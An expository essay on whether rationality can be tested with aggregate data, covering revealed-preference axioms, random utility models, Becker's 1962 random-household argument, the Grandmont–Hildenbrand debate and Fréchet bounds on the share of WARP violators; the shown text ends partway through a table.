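# Can rational choice be falsified when irrational individuals add up to rational-looking aggregate behaviour?

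## What revealed-preference tests check, in one person and in a population

Revealed preference is the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, and economists have since turned it into a test of rationality. If a shopper has one stable ranking of everything she might buy, and always chooses the highest-ranked option she can afford, her purchases will be consistent with one another in particular ways. An economist who knows what she bought and at what prices can check for that consistency without knowing her ranking.

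Individuals regularly fail this check. In one set of supermarket scanner data, 396 of 494 households violated the standard condition, according to *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), and *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of 154 subjects in an investment experiment satisfied it. Populations do better when economists have only the share of people who chose each option, because those shares often look as though rational people had produced them. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, found that spending in a British household survey departs from what a rational population would produce, but by no more than sampling error could explain. Youmbi (2024), however, found evidence against rationality in the same survey, in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*. Caliari and Petri (2024),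 in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, proved that even a population with no rational member can pass.

### Testing one person

A menu is the set of options someone chooses from. A choice function specifies what one person would choose from every menu. Economists call the person rational if a single fixed ranking of the options explains all of these choices, meaning that she always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. "Irrational" means only that no such ranking exists, not that the choices are foolish.

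Rationality in this thin sense is still a demanding condition, because it rules out most choice functions. Suppose the options are tea, coffee and juice. There are four menus with more than one item: the three pairs and the full set. Choosing one item from each gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions, of which only six, one for each possible ranking, are rational. With four options, only 24 of the 20,736 choice functions are rational.

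Rational records of choice can be identified by property alpha, which the economist Amartya Sen studied. It holds when an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. A person who takes tea from the full set, but coffee when only tea and coffee are on offer, violates it. Caliari and Petri rely on Sen's 1971 result that, for someone who picks exactly one option from each menu, property alpha is equivalent to the existence of a ranking from which the person always chooses the highest option available. A ranking implies property alpha because the highest-ranked option in a large set is also the highest in any smaller set that contains it. For the converse, we can build the ranking from the choices, placing the option chosen from the full set first, the option chosen from what remains second, and so on. The highest-ranked option in any menu was chosen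 when the whole menu was still available, so by property alpha the person also chooses it from that menu.

Property alpha also rules out cycles. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea must still pick something when offered all three, and whichever drink she picks is one she rejects in one of the pairs.

Shoppers face only a handful of budgets, each a menu of the bundles of goods they can afford at the prices of the day, so economists work with conditions that apply to a limited list of purchases. They also have to assume that shoppers prefer more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some assumption of this kind the theory can't be tested, because a person indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradicting it. Given the assumption, someone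 who buys one bundle when another cost no more reveals that she likes the purchased bundle at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, she reveals that she likes the purchased one more.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, rules out contradictions between two purchases. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, give a small example with two goods. At prices of 1 and 2, a shopper buys six units of the first good and none of the second, and spends 6. Later the prices are 1 and 3, and she buys two units of the second good and none of the first, again spending 6. On the earlier occasion her later purchase would have cost only 4, so she strictly preferred the six units. On the later occasion the six units still cost exactly what she spent, so she liked them no better than the two. Both cannot be true of one ranking.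 (The literature contains two versions of the pairwise axiom, which treat ties differently; this shopper violates both.)

The generalised axiom, GARP, extends the ban to chains of any length. Aguiar and colleagues borrow an example with three goods, three sets of prices and three purchases. The table shows what each bundle costs at each set of prices.

| Occasion | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
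|---|---|---|---|
| Prices 1: shopper buys bundle 1 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Prices 2: shopper buys bundle 2 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Prices 3: shopper buys bundle 3 | 13 | 25 | 22 |

A consumer buys bundle 1 when bundle 2 is cheaper, bundle 2 when bundle 3 is cheaper, and bundle 3 when bundle 1 is cheaper. Her choices satisfy WARP, which compares them in pairs, because in each pair she could not afford one of the bundles when she bought the other. But they violate GARP, which also checks longer chains, because the three choices together form a cycle. Such examples need at least three goods. With only two, WARP detects every violation that GARP would.

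Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is an exact test: a finite list of purchases satisfies it if and only if some increasing utility function, a numerical score for bundles, accounts for all of them. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to apply this test to data without assuming any particular formula for the score. A shopper who violates GARP has no stable ranking of the kind the theory assumes. Satisfying GARP shows only that the observed purchases could have come from someone with such a ranking.

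### Two ways to test a population

All of this requires several choices by the same person. Large spending surveys mostly lack them, because they interview different households each year. They provide an average, or a distribution of choices, at each date. Economists have built two quite different tests on such data.

The representative-consumer test checks average purchases at each set of prices as if a single shopper had made them. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*, worked out revealed-preference conditions for such a shopper to exist. Rational people do not in general add up to a rational average unless a further condition holds, either about how tastes vary or about how society is run. Varian (1981), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, described how, under certain conditions, the aggregate will look like one consumer if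 a government constantly adjusts taxes and other policies to maximise a fixed measure of social welfare. Kitamura and Stoye likewise point out that tests on average demand in effect add assumptions to the hypothesis that individuals are rational. If the average fails the test, those added assumptions may be wrong and every shopper may still be rational.

The other test drops the single shopper. It starts from choice frequencies, the share of the population that chooses each option from each menu, and checks whether some mixture of rational people with different rankings could have produced them. The mixture is called a random utility model. The name can mislead, since nobody in the population need behave randomly; chance enters only because the economist does not know whose choice she is looking at. (The same mathematics also describes one person whose tastes fluctuate.) In symbols, let μ(R)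 be the share of people with ranking R, and let ρ(a, M) be the share who choose option a from menu M. The model holds if

ρ(a, M) = the sum of μ(R) over all rankings R that place a above everything else in M,

with the same shares μ for every menu. Choice frequencies for which such a μ exists pass the population test. Economists also call them stochastically rational.

Take the following frequencies for the three drinks.

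| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Tea, coffee | 60% | 40% | – |
| Tea, juice | 70% | – | 30% |
| Coffee, juice | – | 60% | 40% |

Thirty percent of people choose coffee from the full menu, and 60% choose it once tea is removed. If everyone is rational, the extra 30% can only be people who rank tea first and coffee second. The same subtraction gives the size of every other group. 20% rank tea first, juice second and coffee third; 20% rank coffee first, tea second and juice third; and the other three rankings have 10% each. The groups add up to 100% and none is negative, so the frequencies pass the test.

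If tea's share against coffee alone were 45% instead of 60%, the group that ranks juice first and tea second would have to make up 45 − 50 = −5% of the population, which is impossible. The result is negative because adding juice to the menu raised tea's share from 45% to 50%. Regularity forbids this. It requires that adding an option never raises the share of another, so if menu N contains menu M and a belongs to M, then ρ(a, N) ≤ ρ(a, M). It is the counterpart of property alpha for frequencies. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, proved that every random utility model satisfies regularity, and that with three options, any choice frequencies that satisfy regularity fit a random utility model.

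Real choices sometimes violate the rule that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the share of an existing option. Im (2024), in slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory*, cites a well-known study of jam tastings in which 30% of customers bought a jar from a display of six varieties and 3% from a display of 24. Customers could buy nothing at either display, and the share who did so was higher at the larger one. Adding a decoy, an option that is plainly worse than one of its rivals and that hardly anyone wants, can also raise that rival's share. So a population can fail the test, and experimenters have found choice frequencies that no mixture of rational people could generate.

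With four or more options regularity no longer suffices. Suppose that 50% choose a when the only alternative is b. Adding c brings the share of a down to 30%, adding d instead also brings it down to 30%, and adding both brings it down to 5%. Each addition lowers the share, as regularity requires. Yet in a rational population c can draw away at most the 20% who prefer it to a, and d another 20%, so at least 10% should still choose a from all four. The full condition covers every case of this sort. For each menu M and each option a in it, compute the Block-Marschak sum

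BM(a, M) = Σ (−1)^|N∖M| ρ(a, N),

where the sum runs over every menu N that contains M, including M itself, and |N∖M| is the number of options in N that are not in M. In words: take the share of a in M, subtract its shares in all menus with one more option, add back its shares in all menus with two more, and continue to the full set. In the example the sum is 50 − 30 − 30 + 5 = −5%.

The frequencies pass the population test if and only if none of these sums is negative. In a rational population they cannot be negative, because each one is a share of people. *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (Saito, 2019) shows that BM(a, M) is the share who rank a above everything else in M and below everything outside M. Block and Marschak established that non-negative sums are necessary, and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient.

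### What choice frequencies leave out

Each line of the drinks table is a marginal distribution, meaning that it describes choices from only one menu. Whether a person is rational depends on how her choices from different menus fit together, so the number of rational people depends on the joint distribution, which gives the share of the population with each complete choice function. With three drinks, there are 24 such functions. Many joint distributions have the same marginals, and Caliari and Petri base their whole analysis on this fact.

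In the table, 50% of people choose tea from the full menu, and 40% choose coffee when offered only tea and coffee. Anyone who does both violates property alpha. The two groups may not overlap, in which case nobody commits this particular violation. But the table is equally consistent with everyone in the 40% also belonging to the 50%. Then the 30% who choose coffee from the full menu must all choose tea when offered only tea and coffee, which also violates property alpha, so at least 70% of the population is irrational. An economist who has only the table cannot tell these populations apart, however large her sample.

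The marginals do set some limits, which statisticians call Fréchet bounds. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

The lower bound on P(A and B) holds because P(A or B), which equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1. If 80% of people take tea from the full menu and 70% take tea over coffee, at least 50% must do both. When the two probabilities add up to less than 1, as 50% and 40% do, the bound is negative and gives no information.

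The bound also shows what the population test can detect. In the altered case, tea has 50% of the full menu but only 45% against coffee, so coffee has 55% of the pair. At least 50 + 55 − 100 = 5% of people must then take tea from the full menu and coffee from the pair, which violates property alpha. This 5% matches the −5% that appeared earlier as the size of an impossible group. In general, at least ρ(a, N) − ρ(a, M) of people must violate property alpha in this way, and this number is positive exactly when regularity fails. The population test rejects when the frequencies cannot be divided among individuals without making some of them irrational. A pass means that at least one division into rational individuals exists, but it is not evidence that this division is the true one.

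A group can also look irrational when every member is rational, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks tea first, then coffee, then juice; another ranks coffee, juice, tea; and a third ranks juice, tea, coffee. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to juice, and two prefer juice to tea. An economist who treated the majority as one person would find a cycle and conclude that the person was irrational. The frequencies still pass the population test, because a population with a third of its members on each ranking would produce them. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows more generally that a random utility model can violate even the weakest version of transitivity for frequencies, which says that if a majority chooses A over B and a majority chooses B over C, A should not lose to C. The same problem can arise when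 a survey treats a household as one shopper. Aguiar and colleagues list conflict between household members among the possible causes of GARP violations, so some households that fail the individual test may consist entirely of people who would pass it.

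## Households that spend at random: Becker's 1962 argument

Market totals, like choice frequencies, can look rational when individuals are not. Gary Becker argued this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He examined the law of demand, the prediction that people buy less of a good when its price rises and their real income stays the same. Economists had confirmed this prediction in many markets but had rarely studied the demand of single households. Critics denied that households maximise anything consistently. Becker proposed that both sides could be right, because a price change alters what people can afford, regardless of how they choose.

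### Impulsive and inert households

Suppose there are two goods, X and Y, each costing 1, and every household has an income of 100. What Becker calls an impulsive household has no preferences and picks a point on its budget line at random, with every point equally likely. One such household's purchases are unpredictable, but a large number of them, choosing independently, will average very close to the middle of the line, at 50 units of each good.

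Suppose the price of X doubles and each household now has an income of 150, just enough to buy 50 of each good at the new prices. Studies of demand commonly use this kind of compensation to separate the effect of a price change from the effect of being poorer. The middle of the new budget line is at 37.5 units of X and 75 of Y, so average purchases of X fall by a quarter. Some households buy more X than before, and none considers the price. The average falls because the new budget line contains fewer bundles with a lot of X.

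Becker did not claim to have invented this model. The economist Zvi Griliches had pointed out to him that R. L. Marris, after a conversation with Harry Johnson, described the same model in a brief appendix in 1957.

Inert households, at the opposite extreme, keep buying what they bought before for as long as they can afford it. After the price change, a household that bought 30 X and 70 Y can continue because this now costs 130, but one that bought 80 X and 20 Y has to change because it would need 180. Every household that has to change was buying more than 50 units of X. If households were spread evenly along the old budget line, those forced to change had been buying 75 units of X on average. None of them can now afford more than 75, so their average almost certainly falls, while the other households buy the same amount as before.

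Becker also wanted to show that irrational households could produce responses of a realistic size. He assumed that after a 10% price rise, the households forced to change would move, on average, to the middle of the new line, and calculated that demand would fall by about 30%. The size of this fall depends heavily on that assumption and is much less certain than its direction. If the same households kept buying as much Y as before and cut back on X only as far as their compensated income required, demand would fall by little more than 2%.

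Many other households lie between these extremes, choosing partly from habit and partly on impulse, and Becker argued that their average demand also falls when the price rises. He also allowed for waste. A household that picks at random from everything it can afford, including bundles that leave money unspent, will on average spend a third of its income on each of the two goods and waste the rest. It still buys less X on average when the price of X rises. Similarly, firms that choose their inputs at random buy less of an input on average when its price rises.

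Becker also called the market's revealed preferences consistent, in the sense that a compensated price change moves average purchases outside the old budget. In the example, the new average of 37.5 X and 75 Y would have cost 112.5 at the old prices, and households had only 100 to spend. The two averages therefore satisfy WARP.

### The average as a single rational shopper

With impulsive households the result is exact, and it holds for any number of goods. Let a household have income m and face prices p₁, …, pₙ. If it buys xᵢ units of good i, the share of its budget that goes to that good is sᵢ = pᵢxᵢ/m, and the n shares add up to 1. Since xᵢ is just sᵢ multiplied by m/pᵢ, drawing a bundle uniformly from the budget is the same as drawing the shares uniformly from all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Nothing in this draw favours one good over another, so every share has the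 same expected value, 1/n. It follows that

average xᵢ = m / (n pᵢ).

Compare a single consumer who maximises the utility function

U = (1/n)(ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ).

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. At her best affordable bundle, one more unit of money must add the same utility whichever good she spends it on, since otherwise she could gain by moving money from one good to another. The gain from spending it on good i is 1/(n pᵢxᵢ), so she spends the same amount, m/n, on every good. Her demand is m/(n pᵢ), exactly the average of the random households. Because an increasing utility function accounts for the average, it passes GARP at every possible list of prices. (In a finite population the match is approximate and improves as the number of households grows.)

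The draw does not have to be uniform, as long as average budget shares do not change with prices. If the average share of good i is αᵢ at all prices, the population's average demand is that of a Cobb-Douglas consumer with weights αᵢ.

Individual households can choose inconsistently even when their average purchases are consistent. Suppose that each household has an income of 1 and chooses twice, first at prices (2, 1) and then at prices (1, 2). Average purchases are (1/4, 1/2) and then (1/2, 1/4). At either set of prices, the average bundle from the other occasion would cost 1.25, so the averages are consistent with WARP. But a household that happens to buy (0.4, 0.2) first and (0.2, 0.4) later violates WARP, because on each occasion the other bundle would have cost only 0.8.

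The two budget lines cross at (1/3, 1/3). A household could have afforded its first purchase at the second prices if that purchase contained at least 1/3 of a unit of the first good. The amount of that good is spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 on the first budget line, so this happens with probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, the second purchase would have been affordable at the first prices with probability 1/3. A violation of WARP requires both, and the draws are independent, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. One household in nine therefore violates WARP, and the other eight pass by luck, because two purchases provide little opportunity for a violation.

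The more purchases a household makes at random, the more likely it is to contradict itself. Suppose each household visits the shop k times at each of the two sets of prices and makes a new random choice each time. It avoids contradiction between the two sets of prices only if none of its purchases at the first prices was affordable at the second, or none of those at the second was affordable at the first. The probability of this is 2(1 − q)ᵏ − (1 − q)²ᵏ, where q is the chance that a single purchase was affordable at the other prices. With two goods, q is 1/3. The table also gives the figures for ten goods, five priced at 2 and five at 1 on the first set of visits, with the prices reversed on the second.

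| Visits at each set of prices | Households that violate, two goods | Households that violate, ten goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 63% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 98% |

With enough visits, nearly every household fails the test, but the average never does. Extra goods do not make households fail sooner here, because a random basket of ten goods tends to contain some of everything and so resembles the average basket more closely than a random basket of two. But with more than two sets of prices, extra goods also allow the longer cycles that only GARP detects. Economists have since used such households to measure the power of revealed-preference tests.

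A rational population could produce the same data. If each household's budget shares were drawn uniformly once and then stayed fixed, every household would be a Cobb-Douglas consumer with its own weights, and none would ever violate GARP. On each occasion, purchases would still be spread along the budget line just as they are when households choose at random. Becker's impulsive population therefore passes the population test as well as the representative-consumer test. Observers could tell the two populations apart only by following the same households over time.

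### What Becker thought he had defended

Becker described the article as a defence of economists' theorems about markets, not necessarily of rational individuals, though he expected some readers to take it as a new defence of economic rationality. Downward-sloping market demand, which economists usually cited as evidence of rationality, was equally consistent with irrational individuals. He blamed a long and sterile quarrel on the failure to distinguish market behaviour from household behaviour. Some economists had inferred from orderly markets that households were rational, while others had denied that markets could be orderly because households were erratic.

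Later readers drew more radical conclusions. Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), argues that budgets alone produce the model's result, so almost any account of how people choose would work equally well. He finds it odd to keep assuming rationality after showing that the assumption is superfluous. *rethinking microeconomics* (2013) applies the point to many ways of making decisions and describes aggregates as "robustly indifferent" to what underlies them.

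Becker's argument threatens welfare economics more than the theory of demand. Economists who estimate how much consumers gain from a lower price usually assume that purchases reflect what people want. If people bought at random, the demand curve would look the same, but the calculated gain would not measure any benefit to them. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, therefore conclude that Becker's argument preserves the claim that markets are orderly but sacrifices the claim that they are optimal. This seems right for evidence from demand curves. Becker showed that such evidence cannot establish that consumers are rational, but he left open whether other evidence could.

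### Kirzner's reply

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied in the same journal in August 1962, six months after Becker's article. Becker answered in February 1963, and Kirzner added a rejoinder. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Kirzner accepted that a crowd of impulsive or habitual buyers might respond to a new price as Becker described, but objected that Becker had not explained where prices come from or why they change.

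For Kirzner, prices adjust because people revise plans that have failed. A buyer who fails to get a good offers more next time, and a seller left with unsold stock asks for less. Buyers who follow dice or habit do not learn from their failures, so their behaviour does not push a wrong price towards the right one. Langlois (2009) likewise objects in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker's consumers take prices as given, so somebody else must set them, presumably firms that notice changes and respond rationally.

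The two men also disagreed about what "rational" meant. Becker meant consistently maximising a well-ordered function. According to Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, who introduced the 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View*, Kirzner replied that Becker had tacitly assumed that individuals pursue objectives, and that this already made them rational. But someone can pursue objectives and still violate WARP, for example by pursuing different ones on different days. In Kirzner's sense, Becker's households might be rational and still fail every revealed-preference test.

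Becker compared households to molecules, whose erratic movements add up to the smooth motion of a large body. Kirzner answered that if molecules acted with a purpose, "no physicist would dare ignore the information", a remark quoted in Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism* (2018). Kirzner's reply is a good reason to study purposes, but it does not show that anyone could recover them from market totals.

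Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report that Becker's reply did not acknowledge Kirzner's objection about prices, but they think later research answered it. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment in which computer programs traded in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both call out prices. The programs made random bids and offers within a budget constraint, and after a few rounds their prices came close to the level at which supply equals demand. This shows that prices can settle without purposeful traders under the rules of one kind of auction. It does not show how shops and factories set prices, and a defender of Kirzner could add that somebody had to design the auction.

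Kirzner conceded Becker's result about purchases at given prices. For revealed preference, this concession matters more than his objection, because the tests take prices as given.

### Grandmont: diversity in place of dice

Impulsive households produce an orderly average because they ignore prices. Real shoppers respond to prices, but Grandmont obtained a similar average from households that each respond in their own fixed way (*Transformations of the commodity space, behavioral heterogeneity, and the aggregation problem*, 1992). He showed that as households become more diverse, in a particular sense, total spending on each good depends less and less on prices. Total demand is then close to that of a Cobb-Douglas consumer and tends to satisfy the weak axiom.

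The construction begins with one demand function, called the generator, which gives a bundle for every combination of prices and income. Each household has its own positive numbers v₁, …, vₙ, one for each good. At prices p₁, …, pₙ, it divides its budget in the proportions the generator gives at prices v₁p₁, …, vₙpₙ. For example, a household with v₁ = 3 reacts to the first good as though it cost three times as much.

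When the price of the first good doubles, every household therefore divides its budget as if its v₁ had doubled instead. Suppose the values of v₁ are spread so widely and evenly that doubling them all hardly changes their distribution. Then for nearly every household that leaves a given pattern of spending, another adopts it, and the average shares barely change. If the logarithm of v₁ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, independently of the other numbers, multiplying the price by k changes the average share of any good by at most about 0.8 × ln k / σ. With σ = 10, doubling the price changes an average share by less than 6 percentage points.

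The argument doesn't require the generator to be rational. The generator must exhaust the budget and depend only on relative prices and real income, but it can violate WARP. If it does, every household built from it does too, because the cost comparisons WARP depends on carry over exactly from the generator to the household. So a population's average demand can be arbitrarily close to consistent even when every household's demand function is inconsistent.

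Kurt Hildenbrand (1998), in *On J.M. Grandmont's Modelling of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, objected that the diversity is largely an illusion. With a standard deviation of 10 in logarithms, a household one standard deviation above the centre treats a good as though it cost about 22,000 times its actual price. As the numbers spread out further, nearly all households behave as the generator would at extreme relative prices, where its budget shares may have stopped changing. If they have, spreading out the numbers makes the households more alike in one important respect, because each household's budget shares barely respond to prices. Hildenbrand called this "behavioral similarity".

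Hildenbrand's example has two goods and a generator whose demand shifts readily to whichever good is cheaper. As the spread grows, about half the households spend almost everything on the first good and half almost everything on the second. Hardly any of them switch after an ordinary price change. The population divides its spending equally between the goods and looks like one Cobb-Douglas consumer, but only because nearly every member already behaves like one. He also proved that changing the generator's demand at all ordinary prices makes no difference in the limit. The result depends on demand as relative prices become extreme, which he thought was no basis for a theory.

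The objection affects whether Grandmont's households are an example of irrational individuals with a rational-looking total. A household whose budget shares never change is a Cobb-Douglas consumer and passes GARP. If most households have nearly constant budget shares at the prices they actually face, they are close to rational at those prices, and any inconsistencies in their demand functions arise at prices they will never see. The total would then look rational because most of the households are close to rational.

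John Quah, in *Demand Is Heterogenous in Grandmont's Model*, replied that this happens only with some generators. He used a simpler version of the model, in which households differ in how they respond to income and the same reasoning applies. If the generator's budget shares level off at very high and very low incomes, Hildenbrand is right. But the shares may keep rising and falling however high or low income gets. When incomes change, some households then raise the share they spend on a good and others lower it. These changes cancel in the average, even though individual households respond strongly.

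Hildenbrand had dismissed such endless fluctuation as "hysteric-like". Quah granted that it would be implausible in a real person, but pointed out that the generator is a device for producing households, and that their behaviour has to be plausible only over the limited range of prices and incomes they actually face. Giraud and Maret (2002), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Large Economies*, later rebuilt the model without such a generator by spreading the population evenly over a whole space of possible budget-share functions. In their version the average shares are exactly constant because households balance one another perfectly, without any of them having to be insensitive.

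The cancelling that Grandmont's interpretation requires is therefore mathematically possible, and Hildenbrand's charge does not hold for every version of the model. This does not show that actual households cancel out in this way. Quah declined to judge whether cancelling or insensitivity better explains orderly demand in practice, and total demand looks the same in both cases.

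## Two budgets: how violators are missed when only shares are seen

An average discards most of the data in a survey. Choice frequencies keep more of it, because they show how many people bought each kind of bundle, but they often still fail to reveal the irrational shoppers whom an average hides. Two sets of prices are enough to show why.

### Four kinds of shopper

Suppose people buy only apples and pears, and each person spends 12 on each of two occasions. Apples cost 2 and pears 1 on the first occasion, and the prices are swapped on the second. The two budget lines cross at four apples and four pears, which cost 12 both times. At these relative prices, one in nine of Becker's random households violated WARP.

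The crossing point divides each budget line into two segments. The inner segment lies inside the other budget, so a shopper could buy any bundle on it at the other prices and have money left over. The outer segment lies beyond the other budget, so she could not afford any bundle on it at the other prices.

On the first line, the inner bundles contain more apples than pears. Five apples and two pears, for example, cost 12 on the first occasion and would cost 9 on the second. On the second line, the inner bundles contain more pears than apples. Two apples and five pears cost 12 on the second occasion and would have cost 9 on the first. Either way, a shopper who buys an inner bundle buys more of the fruit that costs more at the time.

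Let *a* be the share of the population that buys an inner bundle on the first occasion, and *b* the share that does so on the second. Assume for now that nobody buys exactly the crossing bundle. Whether a shopper violates WARP depends only on which segment they choose on each occasion, so there are four kinds of shopper.

| Kind of shopper | First occasion | Second occasion | What she buys more of |
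|---|---|---|---|
| Apple lover | Inner | Outer | Apples both times |
| Pear lover | Outer | Inner | Pears both times |
| Bargain hunter | Outer | Outer | The cheaper fruit each time |
| Violator | Inner | Inner | The dearer fruit each time |

Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting*, likewise count three rational types and one that violates revealed preference. Each time the violator bought a bundle, she could have bought her other one for less. No fixed ranking of bundles fits her purchases, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of quality. Consumers of the other three types cannot contradict themselves, because they could not afford at least one of their two bundles when they bought the other. The same four types arise with any number of goods, as long as the two budgets cross.

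### What the two shares reveal

A survey that interviews different people on each occasion reveals *a* and *b*, but not *v*, the share of people who would buy an inner bundle both times. Hoderlein and Stoye's *Revealed Preferences in a Heterogeneous Population* (2014) showed that such a survey can put limits on the share of consumers who violate WARP but cannot determine it. As far as Caliari and Petri know, that paper was the first to use Fréchet bounds for this purpose.

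The limits follow from a table of the whole population.

| | Inner on the second occasion | Outer on the second occasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner on the first occasion | *v* | *a* − *v* | *a* |
| Outer on the first occasion | *b* − *v* | 1 − *a* − *b* + *v* | 1 − *a* |
| Total | *b* | 1 − *b* | 1 |

The survey fixes the totals, and once we choose a value for *v*, the other three groups follow by subtraction. None of the four can be negative. The apple lovers, *a* − *v*, require that *v* is at most *a*, and the pear lovers, *b* − *v*, that it is at most *b*. The bargain hunters, 1 − *a* − *b* + *v*, require that *v* is at least *a* + *b* − 1. Together,

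max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *v* ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

Every value in this range gives four non-negative groups that add up to the whole population, so the two shares alone cannot narrow the range. The same problem arises with treatments, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without one. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) derives limits of this form on the share of people who would have one outcome without a treatment and the opposite outcome with it.

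The population test asks whether the three consistent kinds of shopper could have produced the shares on their own, so that *v* = 0. The range includes zero exactly when *a* + *b* − 1 is not positive. The population therefore passes if and only if

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

Kitamura and Stoye use this condition as the simplest example of their test. They note that it follows from the Fréchet bounds and credit Rosa Matzkin with showing that it is also sufficient.

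### Three populations

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Population test | Possible share of violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | Pass | 0% to 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Pass | 0% to 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 110% | Fail | Exactly 10% |

In *Non-rationalizable Individuals and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2022), Changkuk Im and John Rehbeck construct a population with the shares in the top row. It consists of 90% bargain hunters and 10% violators, and it passes easily. The only rational population that fits these shares has 80% bargain hunters, 10% apple lovers and 10% pear lovers. An economist who concludes from the pass that everyone is rational will infer apple lovers and pear lovers who do not exist, and will miss the violators. The error matters if she then calculates who gains from cheaper apples. Im and Rehbeck call such a case a false acceptance, meaning that the population passes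 although some of its members are irrational.

When half the population buys an inner bundle on each occasion, we learn even less from the survey, because different mixes of people produce the same shares. Half the people may be apple lovers and half pear lovers, in which case everyone is rational. Half may instead be violators and half bargain hunters, or each of the four types may make up a quarter of the population.

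In the bottom row, everyone buys an inner bundle on the first occasion, so the 10% who buy one on the second occasion must have bought one both times. The remaining 90% are apple lovers and are rational. The population fails the test, and the upper and lower bounds on the share of violators are both 10%, so the economist knows exactly how many there are.

Im and Rehbeck's population also has 10% violators, and it passes. Whether a population passes is therefore a poor guide to how many of its members are irrational, since one that is 90% rational can fail and one that is only half rational can pass.

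### How bargain hunters hide violators

The two populations with 10% violators get different verdicts because their rational members differ. Write *w* for the share of bargain hunters. From the table, *w* = 1 − *a* − *b* + *v*, and rearranging gives

*v* − *w* = *a* + *b* − 1.

So the population passes exactly when violators do not outnumber bargain hunters. Suppose one violator and one bargain hunter swap their second purchases. The violator now has an inner bundle followed by an outer one, which makes her an apple lover, and the bargain hunter has an outer bundle followed by an inner one, which makes her a pear lover. Both are now rational, and the shares have not changed because the same bundles are still bought on each occasion. If there is a bargain hunter for every violator, the economist can explain the shares without any irrational people. Im and Rehbeck's population has nine bargain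 hunters for every violator, while the population that fails has no bargain hunters.

A population with more than half violators will therefore always fail, because violators outnumber bargain hunters. If at least half the people are bargain hunters, the population will pass whatever the rest do. If exactly half are violators, it will pass only if everyone else is a bargain hunter.

When the shares fail the test, the identity also shows that the lower bound on violators, *a* + *b* − 1, is the share of violators minus the share of bargain hunters. If 60% buy an inner bundle on each occasion, at least 20% of the population must be violators, but as many as 60% could be, with the other 40% all bargain hunters.

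If everyone violates WARP, there are no bargain hunters and both shares are 100%. They sum to 200%, so the population fails by the widest possible margin. With two budgets, there is only one way to violate WARP, so violators' purchases cannot offset one another, and only rational people's purchases can hide the violations. With more menus, people can be irrational in opposite ways, and their violations can cancel completely.

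Im and Rehbeck also allowed for people who buy exactly the crossing bundle. This adds two kinds of violator, those who buy the crossing bundle first and an inner bundle second, and those who do the reverse. A population made up entirely of violators, in any mixture, still fails. Violators never buy an outer bundle, and each buys an inner bundle at least once. A rational person who never buys an outer bundle must buy the crossing bundle both times, so a rational population with no outer purchases would have no inner purchases either.

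### Averages of violators

Averaging doesn't hide the violation either if every shopper is a violator. The cost of the average bundle equals the average cost of the individual bundles. *Revealed statistical consumer theory* (Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck, 2019) uses this fact to test average purchases. Every violator's first bundle would cost less than 12 at the second prices, so the average first bundle would too. Likewise, the average second bundle would have cost less than 12 at the first prices. The average purchases therefore violate WARP. Becker's impulsive households had consistent averages at these prices because only one in nine of them was a violator and four in nine were bargain hunters.

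A mixed population can pass either test and fail the other, and Allen and colleagues give an example of each case. Their examples describe one consumer who chooses repeatedly, but the calculation is the same for a population. The table below scales their bundles to a budget of 12.

| | First occasion | Second occasion | Average bundles | Cost of each average at the other prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
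| Shares fail, average passes | 7/12 buy 6 apples; 5/12 buy 12 pears | 7/12 buy 6 pears; 5/12 buy 12 apples | 3.5 apples and 5 pears; then 5 apples and 3.5 pears | 13.5 |
| Shares pass, average fails | Half buy 6 apples; half buy 3 apples and 6 pears | Half buy 6 pears; half buy 6 apples and 3 pears | 4.5 apples and 3 pears; then 3 apples and 4.5 pears | 10.5 |

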